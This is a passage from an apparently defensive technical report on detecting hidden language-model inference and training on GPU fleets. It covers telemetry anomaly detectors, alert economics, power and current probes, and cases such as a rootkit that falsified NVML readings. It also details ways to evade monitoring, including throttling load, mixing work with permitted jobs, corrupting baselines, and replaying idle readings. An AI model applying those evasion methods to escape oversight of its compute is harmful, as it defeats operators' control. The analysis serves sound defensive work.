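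If a hidden model was already running when the team recorded the baseline, the baseline includes its power use, memory use and hours of activity. An alert would come only when the intruder removed the model and the machine returned to its proper state. This is a realistic worry, since the hacking group UNC6508 kept its access to some research networks for more than a year.

A team can reduce the risk by recording new machines before anyone else has access to them and keeping that record alongside the updated baseline. Slow growth then shows up when current activity is compared with the older record. That record also goes stale, so somebody has to examine each large difference and decide whether approved changes explain it.

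### An anomaly detector that needs no labels

*Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this approach on AI hardware. It describes Reveal, a system designed to help cloud operators find performance faults without seeing what their customers run. Reveal collects about 150 kinds of readings ten times a second from a server's processors, GPUs, memory, network and disks. It discards readings that largely duplicate one another and divides the rest into three-second windows, starting a new one every second. Chen and colleagues developed it on more than 30 machine-learning models, in both training and inference.

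Three detectors then score each window. The first measures how many standard deviations the window's readings are from their usual values for that workload. The second, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for readings that normally rise and fall together, so it can detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. The third, an isolation forest, splits the data repeatedly and scores a window by how quickly the splits separate it from the others. Each detector flags roughly the most unusual 1% of windows.

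That cut-off makes each detector flag about 1% of windows even when nothing is wrong. A healthy server produces 86,400 windows a day, so each detector would raise about 864 false alarms per server, or more than a million a day across 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. The cut-off can also miss hidden inference. If hidden inference occupied 30% of the windows used to set the cut-off, a detector that flags 1% of those windows could catch at most one in thirty of the windows with hidden inference. It might catch even fewer, because such a common pattern might not count as unusual.

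Requiring at least two detectors to agree reduces the number of flags. If their errors were independent, about 3% of windows would have at least one flag, but only 0.03% would have two or more. The true reduction must be smaller, because the detectors use the same readings and their errors will tend to coincide. A 2026 revision of the paper, which renames the system Unveil, counts a window as anomalous only when two of the three detectors agree. Chen and colleagues report a "healthy contamination" of 0% with this vote and 3.3% when any one detector is enough. This measure counts flagged windows that match a known fault, so it is not a false-positive rate and can't be compared with Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06%.

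Measuring a proper false-positive rate would require someone to decide whether anything was really wrong in each window. Chen and colleagues consider such labelling unconvincing and far too expensive, except for faults they introduced themselves. The window length also affects which periods are flagged. When they halved it, most flagged episodes still overlapped with one flagged at the original length, but in a typical run the two settings shared only half of their combined flagged time.

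Reveal did find real faults. While two servers were fine-tuning a DeepSeek model, it flagged periods when the processors kept waiting for data from the wrong part of memory. Correcting this cut the running time by about 6%, but this permitted improvement also produced new alerts. It concentrated the work on fewer processor cores, which raised flags for uneven processor load from 6.9% to 10.4% of anomalies.

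All of these anomalies are performance problems, and a hidden model that runs smoothly may cause none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a stable fault present from the beginning can go undetected, and the same would be true of a hidden model present from the beginning. Their study shows that general anomaly detection is practical on AI servers, using less than 2% of processor time, but they did not test whether the method finds unsanctioned inference.

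### Thresholds, baselines and job records

A fixed threshold, such as an alert whenever an idle machine draws more than 200 W for ten minutes, is easy to explain, and an intruder cannot gradually shift it. It suits machines with a narrow purpose. Chen and colleagues object that on a mixed fleet, thresholds often need separate tuning for each workload, and that a cloud operator does not know which workload is running.

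Simple detection rules can produce far more false alarms than correct alerts. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) tested a short decision tree that looked for hidden cryptocurrency mining using each application's GPU load and memory use. It caught 80% of the mining samples and wrongly flagged 20% of the legitimate GPU-heavy applications. At those rates, the 10,000-GPU fleet would produce 8 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, a precision of 0.4%. Tanana deliberately chose demanding applications, so the false alarm rate might be lower on a normal mix of work. The test covered mining on virtual machines, so the error rate for inference is unknown.

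Learned baselines need less tuning, but their failures can be harder to understand. In the revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested Prodigy, an earlier system that learns from healthy runs. More than half of its values for new healthy runs exceeded its own alert threshold. They also criticise eACGM, which learns from recent data, such as the past hour's. Machine-learning jobs often run for much longer than that, so the detector may learn misleading patterns, including those of a hidden model that has been running since the morning.

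Job records can also raise precision by letting the team clear alerts that valid jobs explain. To raise it from 3% to 50% in the fleet example, the team would have to clear about 97% of the 306 false alerts without clearing any of the ten real ones. If they cleared 95%, 15 false alerts would remain, and precision would be about 39%. If they also mistakenly cleared two of the hidden models because those ran inside valid jobs, precision would fall to about 34% and the team would miss both models. Even 34% is more than ten times the precision of the detector alone, and reaching it requires no improvement in the GPU readings.

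Kadel's system uses workload information to separate behaviour that a job explains from behaviour that suggests a fault. Researchers have few chances to test this idea on other fleets because, according to *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, many public GPU telemetry datasets leave out the scheduler's records of changes in a machine's state.

After repeated false alarms from an evaluation job, a busy analyst will write an exclusion, an instruction to ignore such jobs in future. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion for any job named "eval" can outlive the project that needed it and hide any later job with that name, whatever it actually does. Giving each exclusion an owner and an expiry date limits the damage.

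### The cost of acting on an alert

If an analyst needs half an hour per alert, the 316 alerts in the fleet example take 158 hours, or a working day for about 20 people. That is 16 hours for each hidden model found. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the total to about 20 alerts, and the work to one hour per hidden model found.

Security teams already have more alerts than they can examine, and GPU monitoring would add to them. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a typical figure of more than 17,000 alerts a week for a large organisation, over 51% of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The two figures probably differ so widely because they count different things. An alert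 can correctly report a forbidden program and still have nothing to do with an attack.

Stopping jobs automatically saves analysts' time, but false alarms then interrupt users' legitimate work. In a training job that keeps 512 GPUs synchronised, stopping the process on one GPU halts the other 511. If the job last saved its progress half an hour earlier, the mistake wastes 256 GPU-hours. A false-positive rate of 3.06% would flag about 16 of those GPUs in a single round of testing if errors fell at random. Stopping an approved model server by mistake cuts off its customers immediately.

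Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is correct, $C_s$ the cost of stopping a legitimate job and $C_h$ the harm from leaving a hidden model running. Stopping at once is the better choice, compared with doing nothing, only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_s}{C_h}.$$

At 3.1% precision, stopping a flagged workload is justified only if the unsanctioned use would do at least 31 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. A few hours of stolen computing on one GPU will seldom do that much harm. A spy's model inside a hospital network might, because the main harm would come from the intrusion rather than the electricity used.

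Most alerts call for a response somewhere between stopping the job and ignoring the alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for this situation, where acting on every signal is expensive but the detector is useless if the team ignores them all. On a GPU fleet, the team can use the wait to save the process list and recent readings, check the job record and ask the user what the job is for. Telephoning the user is safer than sending a message, because an intruder who has stolen the account may see the message first.

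## Hidden inference kept small or mixed with permitted work

When a monitoring team raises its alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, it also lets a hidden model do more work without triggering an alarm. An evader can stay below the threshold without falsifying any readings by running less inference, running it at other times or mixing it with work the owner permits. Each method has a drawback for the evader, usually lower output, speed or quality, and none eliminates all the computing that inference requires.

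### The minimum cost of inference

A model's weights have to be held in some memory while it runs. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up the same 16 GB whether it answers a thousand questions an hour or one. A user could lower the GPU's reported memory use by keeping the weights in the server's main memory and sending them to the GPU again for each pass. But an H100's PCIe link carries at most about 64 GB/s in one direction, so each pass of the 16 GB model would take at least a quarter of a second, limiting a single user to about four tokens a second. PCIe traffic would stay at its maximum while the model ran.

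Larger models are harder to conceal because they take up more GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it occupies seven 80 GB GPUs even when nobody is using it.

Each token also requires computation and memory traffic. At the speed limits worked out earlier, generating a million tokens (about 750,000 words) in a single stream occupies an H100 for at least 80 minutes. In batches of 32 sequences, each with 4,000 tokens of context, it could take as little as five minutes. The arithmetic alone would take 16 seconds at the GPU's peak rate.

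Each token takes a small, unavoidable amount of compute, so a million tokens a day need only a small part of one GPU's time. For a workload that small, memory use is often a more useful signal than GPU load, because it stays the same however slowly the model runs.

### Ways of making the load less noticeable

Running inference slowly lowers average utilisation, memory activity and power draw. At a tenth of full speed, the million tokens would take 13 hours instead of 80 minutes. That delay would annoy someone waiting for a reply, but it hardly matters for a batch of documents left to run overnight.

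Slowness is a bigger drawback for hidden training than for hidden inference. In one round of their experiments on disguised training, Rahman and Tajdari left the GPU idle for up to 95% of a run, which makes the same work take up to 20 times as long. The classifier from the previous round still recognised 83–100% of that round's single-GPU disguises, depending on the strategy. They conclude that padding training with idle time, or diluting it with other work, would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) directly measured the slowdown from four disguises and found that they cut training throughput by 28% to 69%. Neither study disguised a model that was only generating text, so these slowdowns may not carry over to inference.

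Running hidden inference only at certain times removes the GPU load between sessions but doesn't reduce it during them. Unloading the weights between sessions also frees GPU memory, but each reload causes another burst of PCIe traffic. At night the GPUs are free, so hidden inference doesn't slow anyone's work, but one busy GPU in an idle rack is easy to see. During the day the extra load blends in, but it competes with permitted jobs, and their users may complain.

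Switching from a model with 70 billion parameters to one with 8 billion cuts both the memory for the weights and the memory traffic per pass by a factor of nearly nine. Quality also drops, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. The small local model in Dreadnode's malware prototype, for example, needed the developer's help to reach its goal.

Spreading the work across machines lowers the load on each one but raises the total. If an evader takes a batch of 32 requests from one GPU and gives one request to each of 32 GPUs, every GPU needs its own copy of the weights, 512 GB in all. Each GPU also reads its whole copy to produce a single token, so the total weight traffic is 32 times as high. The team could find any of 32 unexplained processes instead of just one, and would then know what to look for on the other machines. Splitting a single model across several machines avoids the extra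 copies, but they must then exchange intermediate results for every token, which adds network traffic and delay.

An evader can also run the hidden model on a GPU that is already serving a permitted one. GPU utilisation barely changes if it is already close to 100%. Memory activity and power rise if the permitted server had spare capacity. Otherwise, its users get slower answers, because both models wait for the same memory during decoding. The hidden model's weights also need GPU memory, which the permitted server may already have reserved. The evader can avoid loading a second set of weights by sending requests to the permitted model, but those requests then appear in the server's log.

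Kimpson (2026) tested this kind of mixing in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using hidden training on one H200 and a current probe on the GPU's power supply. His detector learned only from recordings of the declared work, which was prefill, decode and idling. It flagged every five-second window of training alongside declared inference, even when training took only a quarter of the GPU's time.

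Hidden inference would probably be harder to detect this way. The reference recordings already contain decode, and the detector uses the pattern of the current, not its strength. A second model generating text could therefore look like more of the declared work. Kimpson did not test this.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines ways of building compliance checks into AI hardware, warns that evaders who can test against a copy of the detector could keep modifying a forbidden workload until it passes, and that this may sometimes be worth the lost efficiency. It also suggests that an adversary may find it hard to keep a complicated false story consistent across several sources of data. For example, a slow model may pass a check on power but fail one on memory or job records.

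### How small a load the fleet's total can reveal

Suppose a team forecasts how much of its fleet's capacity the permitted work will use in each hour, then subtracts the forecast from the measured use. Let $d$ be the share of capacity that hidden work takes, and let the forecast be wrong by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If the errors in different hours are independent, the average difference over $n$ hours has an expected value of $d$ and a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The size of the signal in standard errors is therefore

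$$z = \frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{zs}{d}\right)^2.$$

Hidden work that takes 1% of capacity uses the equivalent of 100 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000. If the forecast is typically wrong by 5%, the extra load reaches three standard errors after 225 hours, or about nine days.

| Hidden load on 10,000 GPUs | Share of capacity | Time to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
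| 500 GPUs | 5% | 9 hours |
| 100 GPUs | 1% | 9.4 days |
| 50 GPUs | 0.5% | 37.5 days |
| 10 GPUs | 0.1% | 2.6 years |

Halving the hidden load quadruples the wait, so the method quickly becomes useless as loads shrink. For one GPU that generates a million tokens a day in a single stream, the formula gives a wait of about 80,000 years.

Nine days is also a little optimistic, because after 225 hours the expected signal only equals three standard errors, and random error will push the measured average below that level half the time. The team needs about 540 hours, or just over three weeks, for a 95% chance of crossing it. At the 2,500 tokens a second per GPU used in the earlier one-day account, an evader using 100 GPUs would produce about 200 billion tokens in the first 225 hours.

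A load concentrated on a few machines is easier to detect by checking each GPU than by checking the fleet's total. If the hidden work fully occupies 100 GPUs that should be idle, an hourly check of each GPU would find it at once. An evader might therefore accept the extra overhead of spreading the work. If the hidden work used 1% of each of the 10,000 GPUs, and the forecast error for an individual GPU were 20%, checking GPU by GPU would take 3,600 hours (150 days) to reach three standard errors. The team would also be running 10,000 tests, and with normally distributed errors, about 14 of them would pass three standard errors by chance.

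But spreading the work that thinly would require a copy of the 16 GB model on every GPU, or 160 TB of memory in total. The owner would probably notice the missing memory before the missing 1% of capacity.

### Errors that do not average out

Averaging works only if the errors are independent, and the example gives reason to doubt that they are. If 10,000 GPUs each had an independent forecast error of 20%, most of the errors would cancel out, leaving an error of only 0.2% for the whole fleet. The example's fleet error of 5% therefore means that the forecasts for many GPUs are wrong in the same direction at the same time, perhaps because demand for a chatbot rose everywhere at once.

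Errors also persist from one hour to the next. If demand is higher than forecast at 10:00, it will probably still be higher at 11:00. When each hour's error has a correlation of $\rho$ with the previous one, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further hour, $n$ hours are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, the team needs 19 times as much data, and nine days becomes about six months. Taking a reading every minute does not help much, since sixty readings with nearly the same error contain little more information than one.

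A biased forecast is worse, because no amount of data removes the bias. If permitted work uses a share $b$ more than the forecast, the average difference settles at $d+b$. If the forecast is too high by 1% of capacity, $b$ is −1%, which cancels out hidden work that takes 1%. If the forecast is too low by 1%, the alarm goes off after about nine days even when there is no hidden work. The team therefore can't rely on detecting loads smaller than the forecast's possible bias. In the earlier one-day account, a 9% error in the benchmark amounted to more than 8% of the fleet's capacity.

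An operator who supplies the information behind the forecast can deliberately bias it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which an operator tries to show an inspector that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. One weakness is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they do more operations than the job strictly needs, and an operator could use that gap for hidden work. Inference has a similar gap if the forecast assumes that a server processes a standard instruction afresh for every prompt when it actually reuses stored results. In the one-day account, a 300-token instruction would leave enough capacity for a hidden model that keeps 3.3 GPUs busy all day.

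The closest measured example is in Kimpson's experiment, where the fault was in the reference recordings, not in a load forecast. Kimpson set the detector's alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work, at a level that 5% of the windows in them exceeded. When those recordings were sound, the detector found all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows in the recordings raised the threshold so far that the detector missed all the training in one of the runs where training and inference ran side by side. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspector would have had no sign of a problem.

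An honest mistake had a similar effect. The detector missed all 188 episodes when Kimpson left idling and prefill out of the recordings that defined normal work but kept idling in those that set the threshold. Testing the detector on known training revealed this mistake, because the detector flagged only 0.17% of it. The same test did not reveal the deliberate corruption, because the detector still recognised training that ran alone on the GPU.

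If the bias stays constant, the team can compare two periods and look for a change. In the 1% example, this takes 450 hours on each side of the change because both averages contain error, and it misses a load that was there from the beginning. The team can check more directly by moving all permitted requests off a server for an hour. The forecast for that server is then close to zero, with almost no error, so any remaining load needs an explanation. A careful evader might notice that the requests have stopped and pause, but the weights would still be in memory unless the evader removed them in time.

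### When a small workload is worth running

Whether these limits matter depends on how much inference the evader needs. An employee who asks a private chatbot 50 questions a day and gets 300-token answers needs about 72 seconds of decode time on an H100. A reasoning model that writes 100 times as much before each answer would need about two hours, still less than a tenth of one GPU's day.

A spy may need little more. Suppose an intruder wants a model inside the victim's network to pick out the interesting parts of 10 million words of stolen email. At the prefill rate used in the one-day account, the 8-billion-parameter model could read it all in about nine minutes. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the intruder could spread those minutes over a month. The more serious problem is that a small model makes mistakes and might overlook a crucial message.

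Someone selling access to a stolen model, however, earns less if they serve fewer requests to keep the load small, and their customers won't wait until the owner's GPUs are free. An operator who breaks an international agreement may also need a lot of computing to gain anything from it. But a small share of a big enough site can still be a lot of computing, as the example with 100 GPUs shows.

### Cryptocurrency miners that limit their load

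The best field evidence comes from cryptocurrency mining, because researchers have no comparable record of hidden language models that ran slowly to avoid discovery. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues used counters built into ordinary processors to recognise miners on two laptops. Their random forest distinguished 11 cryptocurrencies from 11 demanding ordinary tasks, such as video encoding and games, with at least 99.9% average accuracy.

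They predicted that a miner could avoid detection by limiting its work or running other calculations alongside it, but they did not test such a miner. Either method would lower its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second at the puzzle that earns the currency, and so its profit. They assumed that attackers, wanting the highest profit, would not give up any hash rate. That assumption was already doubtful, because their introduction cites miners that stopped working while the victim was using the computer.

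Later campaigns show that attackers do accept the loss. The malware that Akamai caught on its decoy model server capped its Monero miner at 50% of the CPU, which Akamai interprets as an attempt to stay unnoticed. Akamai found it because the attackers sent their commands to a decoy, so the case doesn't show whether the cap would have evaded a load monitor. The miner also ran on the CPU and put no load on the GPU.

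Microsoft (2026) described a GPU mining campaign in May of that year. The attackers used fake copies of hardware utilities to reach people likely to own powerful graphics cards. Their malware recorded GPU use and the time since the last keyboard or mouse input. Every five seconds it checked whether to pause mining, and it stopped the miner when GPU use was high or the device was not idle. This hides the miner from a user who would notice a game running slowly. On a monitored fleet it would tend to expose the miner, because all the load would fall on machines that were supposed to be idle.

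The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers took over clusters that ran Ray, an open-source program for distributing AI work across many machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) confirm in *ShadowRay 2.0*, their report for the security firm Oligo, that the attackers limited their load by having the malicious code count a cluster's processors and GPUs and request 60% of them. That is still a large load, and the limit did not apply to each machine. On one cluster with more than a thousand machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 100% processor use on 60% of the cluster, so checks of individual machines would have found hundreds at full load.

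The GPU evidence from the campaign is less clear. Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while programs held 23.9 GB of GPU memory, which Lumelsky and Elbaz take as a sign of a hidden miner. However, an idle language model would produce the same readings, and these clusters were built for AI work. Distinguishing the two would require readings from another source.

Limiting the load can make financial sense even for a miner. The victim pays for the electricity, so the attacker's income depends on the hash rate multiplied by the time before discovery. Running at half speed earns more if it more than doubles that time. None of these accounts shows whether it did. They also describe only discovered campaigns, and miners who limit the load most are the least likely to be caught.

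Inference differs from mining in several ways, some of which make it easier to hide and others harder. Every guess a miner makes has the same small chance of earning money, so halving the work halves the expected income. A few minutes of inference can be worth nearly as much to a spy as a whole day of it, so the spy gives up much less by keeping the workload small. Miners also repeat one calculation that permitted work seldom resembles, whereas a hidden model may perform the same operations as the approved model next to it. However, a miner loses little by stopping the moment someone touches the keyboard, while a language model has to keep gigabytes of weights in memory or load them again. A chatbot that ran only on idle machines would also be unavailable whenever they were busy.

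## Falsified readings and measurements from outside the machine

An intruder with administrator rights can run a hidden model at full speed, instead of keeping it small, and change the figures that the machine reports. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, like most of the detectors described so far, relies on those figures being unaltered.

### From the chip to the dashboard

To produce a power reading, a sensor on the GPU board measures the current, and the GPU's firmware, the software built into the device, converts the measurement to watts. The value then passes through the driver, NVML and a collector to the central database and its dashboard. One common collector, DCGM Exporter, publishes readings on a network port for the database to fetch.

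| Step | Who can change the reading there |
|---|---|
| Sensors and counters | Someone with physical access to the board |
| Firmware | Someone who can get around the GPU's check that NVIDIA signed the firmware |
| Driver | An administrator of the machine |
| NVML | An administrator, for every program; an ordinary user, only for programs that user starts |
| Collector | An administrator of the machine |
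| Network | Anyone who controls a device on the route, if the connection is unencrypted |
| Database and dashboard | Anyone with administrator access to those systems |

Tampering near the start of this path falsifies more of the readings. If an intruder alters only the collector, nvidia-smi on the machine still shows the true figures, and comparing the two would expose the change. If the intruder alters the driver, nvidia-smi and the collector show the same false figures, so their agreement doesn't prove that the readings are accurate.

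### The SANSAR intrusion

In late October 2026, intruders used an altered copy of NVML to hide cryptocurrency mining. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) summarises an account of the intrusion by Elastic Security Labs, a security company's research team, which tracks the intruders as REF3364.

The group entered through an exposed job-submission component of Ray, which the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers also abused. It submitted jobs that ran nvidia-smi and sent the list of GPUs to an outside server. After gaining administrator rights, it installed SANSAR, a toolkit that starts and stops miners on CPUs and GPUs. SANSAR receives its commands over Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic.

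The intruders used a rootkit, software that changes what the operating system reports about itself, to remove chosen processes, files and network connections from the machine's lists. Their altered NVML also filtered the process information. It reported GPU utilisation as 0% and replaced the real temperature with random values between 36 and 46 °C and the real power with random values between 100 and 200 W.

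Each of these figures is believable, but the combination is less so. The H100s in the earlier power measurements drew about 73 W when idle and 126 W with a model loaded, so 200 W at zero utilisation would be suspicious. Real temperature also changes gradually. If the library picks a new random value for every reading, the reported temperature can jump by ten degrees and back within seconds, and the autocorrelation between successive readings will be close to zero. A team could easily test for this, but an intruder who replayed readings recorded from an idle GPU would pass the test.

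The Hacker News does not list memory use among the falsified readings. A miner may need little GPU memory, but a language model has to keep its weights there, so an intruder hiding a model would also have to falsify the memory figure. Although the intruders in this case only mined, a library that reports an idle GPU while a miner runs could do the same for a language model, because the method doesn't otherwise depend on what the GPU is computing.

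The rootkit affected only what the machine reported. The miners' packets still had to cross the network switch, and the server still drew the extra power. The switch could have shown a lasting connection to an unfamiliar address, though it might not have shown anything recognisable as Tor, because the intruders also installed a program that disguises Tor traffic.

An altered NVML does not change the power and temperature readings that a server's management chip takes. A team that already collects those readings could compare them with NVML's without buying more hardware. A server administrator can sometimes change the chip's settings, so the team should use separate passwords for the chip and restrict access to it from the server.

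The rootkit's loader was in the boot image, the file the machine starts from, so restarting would not remove it. Checking the NVML library file from the running system is also unreliable, because the rootkit can hide files. It is safer to start the server from a clean disk and compare the server's installed copy of the library with NVIDIA's original.

### When the readings stop

Stopping the readings takes less access than falsifying them. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter that let an outsider stop the software without a password. The security firm Lava discovered the flaw, and NVIDIA rated its severity 8.2 out of 10 in a bulletin published on 28 July 2026.

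The exporter included pages that developers use to examine its performance. Some kept a request open for as long as the caller asked, and each open request used memory. Enough requests at once could exhaust the memory and crash the exporter. The load could also slow the permitted work on the same server. NVIDIA fixed this in version 4.8.2 by turning the pages off by default.

Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet, with over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the vulnerable pages. None encrypted the readings or required a password. Before breaking in, an intruder could therefore learn which GPUs were idle and when, information needed to imitate normal use.

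A crashed exporter can look harmless on a dashboard. A rule such as "alert if an idle GPU draws more than 200 W" has nothing to evaluate when readings stop, so it doesn't fire. Some graphs also extend the last known value across a gap. The team needs a separate rule that compares the machines that should be reporting with those that are. With readings every ten seconds, this rule could raise an alert after a machine misses three in a row.

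A machine could generate about 250,000 tokens during even a 20-minute gap in monitoring, at the single-stream limit of 209 tokens a second calculated earlier. A gap doesn't prove tampering, but it justifies checking what the machine was doing during that time.

One such check uses the running total of energy that NVML keeps for most data-centre GPUs. If the exporter is down for 20 minutes, a GPU that idles at 75 W would use 90 kilojoules in that time if it stayed idle. If the total has risen by 400 kilojoules when the exporter returns, the GPU averaged 333 W during the gap. The check works against an outsider who has only crashed the exporter, but an administrator could falsify the total too, and restarting the driver resets it.

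Attackers inside a machine also deliberately stop it from keeping records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes a mining campaign that the security firm Group-IB identified in May 2026, in which intruders stopped the main logging services and altered login records. Group-IB advises sending logs immediately to a separate system that an intruder cannot alter. If a team also does this with GPU readings, the readings from before the intrusion are safe, and the time at which the readings stopped or changed is evidence too.

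### Power meters on the server, rack and building

A power meter outside the machine is the simplest check on falsified readings. The team adds up the power that the GPUs report, adds the usual draw of the other equipment, and compares the total with the meter reading. If a GPU reports 150 W but draws 600 W, the meter reads 450 W higher than the total.

Whether one GPU's extra power is visible depends on how many others share the meter. Let $N$ be the number of GPUs, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between each GPU's actual power and the power the team expects, and $\Delta P$ the hidden model's extra power. If the differences are independent, the total varies by $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, and one reading shows the hidden model at three standard deviations only if

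$$\Delta P > 3\sigma\sqrt{N}.$$

For a rack of 32 GPUs, the right-hand side is about $17\sigma$. If every GPU should be idle and each stays within about 2 W of its usual draw, 34 W of extra power is enough. If the GPUs are busy with varied work and $\sigma$ is 50 W, the extra power must be nearly 850 W, which is more than a single H200 normally draws.

Averaging readings makes the signal easier to detect. The table shows how many one-minute readings from the busy rack must be averaged before the expected signal reaches three standard errors. The extra power is the measured decode power minus the draw of an idle H200 with a model loaded, about 121 W. These two measurements came from different machines, so the values are rough.

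| Hidden work on one H200 | Extra power | Idle rack | Busy rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream of text | 30–95 W | Usually visible at once | 1.3–13 hours |
| A batch of 32 | About 170 W | Visible at once | 25 minutes |
| A large batch with long answers | About 580 W | Visible at once | 3 minutes |

Errors that GPUs share do not average out in the rack's total, just as they do not in the fleet's. If demand keeps every GPU 10 W above the forecast, the rack draws 320 W more than forecast for as long as the demand lasts.

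A meter closer to the GPU needs less averaging. With the same variation of 50 W per GPU, a meter on a single server with eight GPUs would show a hidden load of about 424 W in one reading. On the supply to 10,000 GPUs, the hidden load would have to reach 15 kW, equivalent to about 26 GPUs running large batches or about 250 GPUs each running a single stream at an extra 60 W.

A meter's reading rate matters if the aim is to recognise the kind of work rather than measure the total amount. Kimpson and colleagues expect that inspectors could add and protect rack or building meters that take around ten readings a second. In simulations, they looked for the regular cycle of a large training run at that level. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the meter took two or more readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

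They also simulated eight ways to hide the cycle. The most effective, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training a model equally well this way took 93% to 267% more computing.

None of this transfers to hidden inference, because inference was the declared work in the simulation and the detector was designed to ignore it. Kimpson and colleagues modelled text generation as irregular noise with no characteristic cycle, because a server keeps adding and removing requests. Hidden inference on a training cluster would therefore add noise but not the signal that the detector detects.

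Network switches, which also measure from outside the machine, can reveal that a model is being downloaded but show little about its use. Downloading 16 GB of weights over a connection of one gigabit a second takes at least 128 seconds at full capacity, which is easy to see. Even at 2,500 tokens a second and about four bytes a token, the model's answers add only roughly 10 kilobytes a second of traffic, far less than a video call. The switch does record which addresses the server contacted, and a rootkit on the server cannot remove those entries.

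### A current probe on one GPU

A probe on the GPU's power cable captures much finer detail than a rack meter. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changing current, around the cable supplying an NVIDIA H200. They sampled the coil's output about ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. The coil does not respond to steady current, so it shows the timing of the GPU's work but not its average power.

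The 930 ordinary recordings included 510 training runs of 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, 170 recordings of inference with the same models, and 250 of an idle GPU or computing tasks unrelated to AI. A random forest first separated AI recordings from the rest, then training from inference. On models it had not seen, it classified about 97% of recordings correctly. Labeling every recording as training would have scored 55%.

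The most recognisable part of training was the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights after the backward pass. It moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic, so the current drops and fluctuates in a different pattern. Nearly all the useful information was below 20 kHz, and the classifier lost little when Gargiulo and Kulp discarded most of the samples, still scoring 94.6% at about 38,000 samples a second.

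They then made 680 recordings in which the operator disguised training as inference. The next table gives the detection rates for two classifiers, as 95% ranges across the 17 models. One classifier was trained only on ordinary recordings, while the other was also trained on the three disguises it was not tested on.

| What the operator did | Trained on ordinary recordings | Trained on other disguises too |
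|---|---|---|
| Split the weight update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttled the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixed training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixed LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA was the hardest to detect because it changes so few weights. Its update took up about 1% of each recording, too little to shift features that the classifier calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the update itself. If $e(t)$ is the strength of the current's variation and $\bar e(t)$ is its average over 20 milliseconds, the depth of the deepest dip is

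$$D = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar e(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)}.$$

In the disguised LoRA recordings, $D$ was typically about 0.68, so the current's variation briefly fell to about a third of its usual strength. The rule flags a deep dip as training if most of the remaining signal is below 10,000 cycles a second, since idle periods have a different pattern. The rule raised detection to between 98% and 100% for the classifier trained on other disguises. It caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but Gargiulo and Kulp had used those recordings to set its threshold. When they set the threshold on one part of the recordings and tested it on another, it caused some false alarms.

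The experiment did not test hidden inference. In its "inference" recordings, the models repeatedly processed batches of 512-token texts without generating any text, so the recordings cover prefill but not decode. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show how well a model that is writing text can be recognised. The additional rule would not help either, because it searches for weight updates and inference has none.

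Kimpson later applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings from another H200 set-up. The classifier that had learned from disguises labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. The other labelled only 2.4% of prefill that way, but missed every window of one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. An inspector without labelled recordings from the site could not have known which mistake to expect.

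### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson built a detector from recordings of declared work, and it caught hidden training very reliably when those recordings were sound. The result closest to a test of hidden inference came when he left prefill out of the recordings but kept decode. The detector flagged every prefill window, even though prefill is part of inference. An unapproved program that mostly reads documents might therefore be noticeable on a GPU declared to only generate text, but this case is narrow because nearly every language server does both. Kimpson did not test an undeclared model running decode alongside the declared model's, which is what an operator hiding inference would most naturally do.

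Some of his other results suggest how sensitive the comparison is. A reference built from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. A detector that picks up the change from one day to the next might also detect a different model, but it would raise many false alarms unless its reference covered several days. His full reference did, and it flagged 0.6% of decode windows on the test day.

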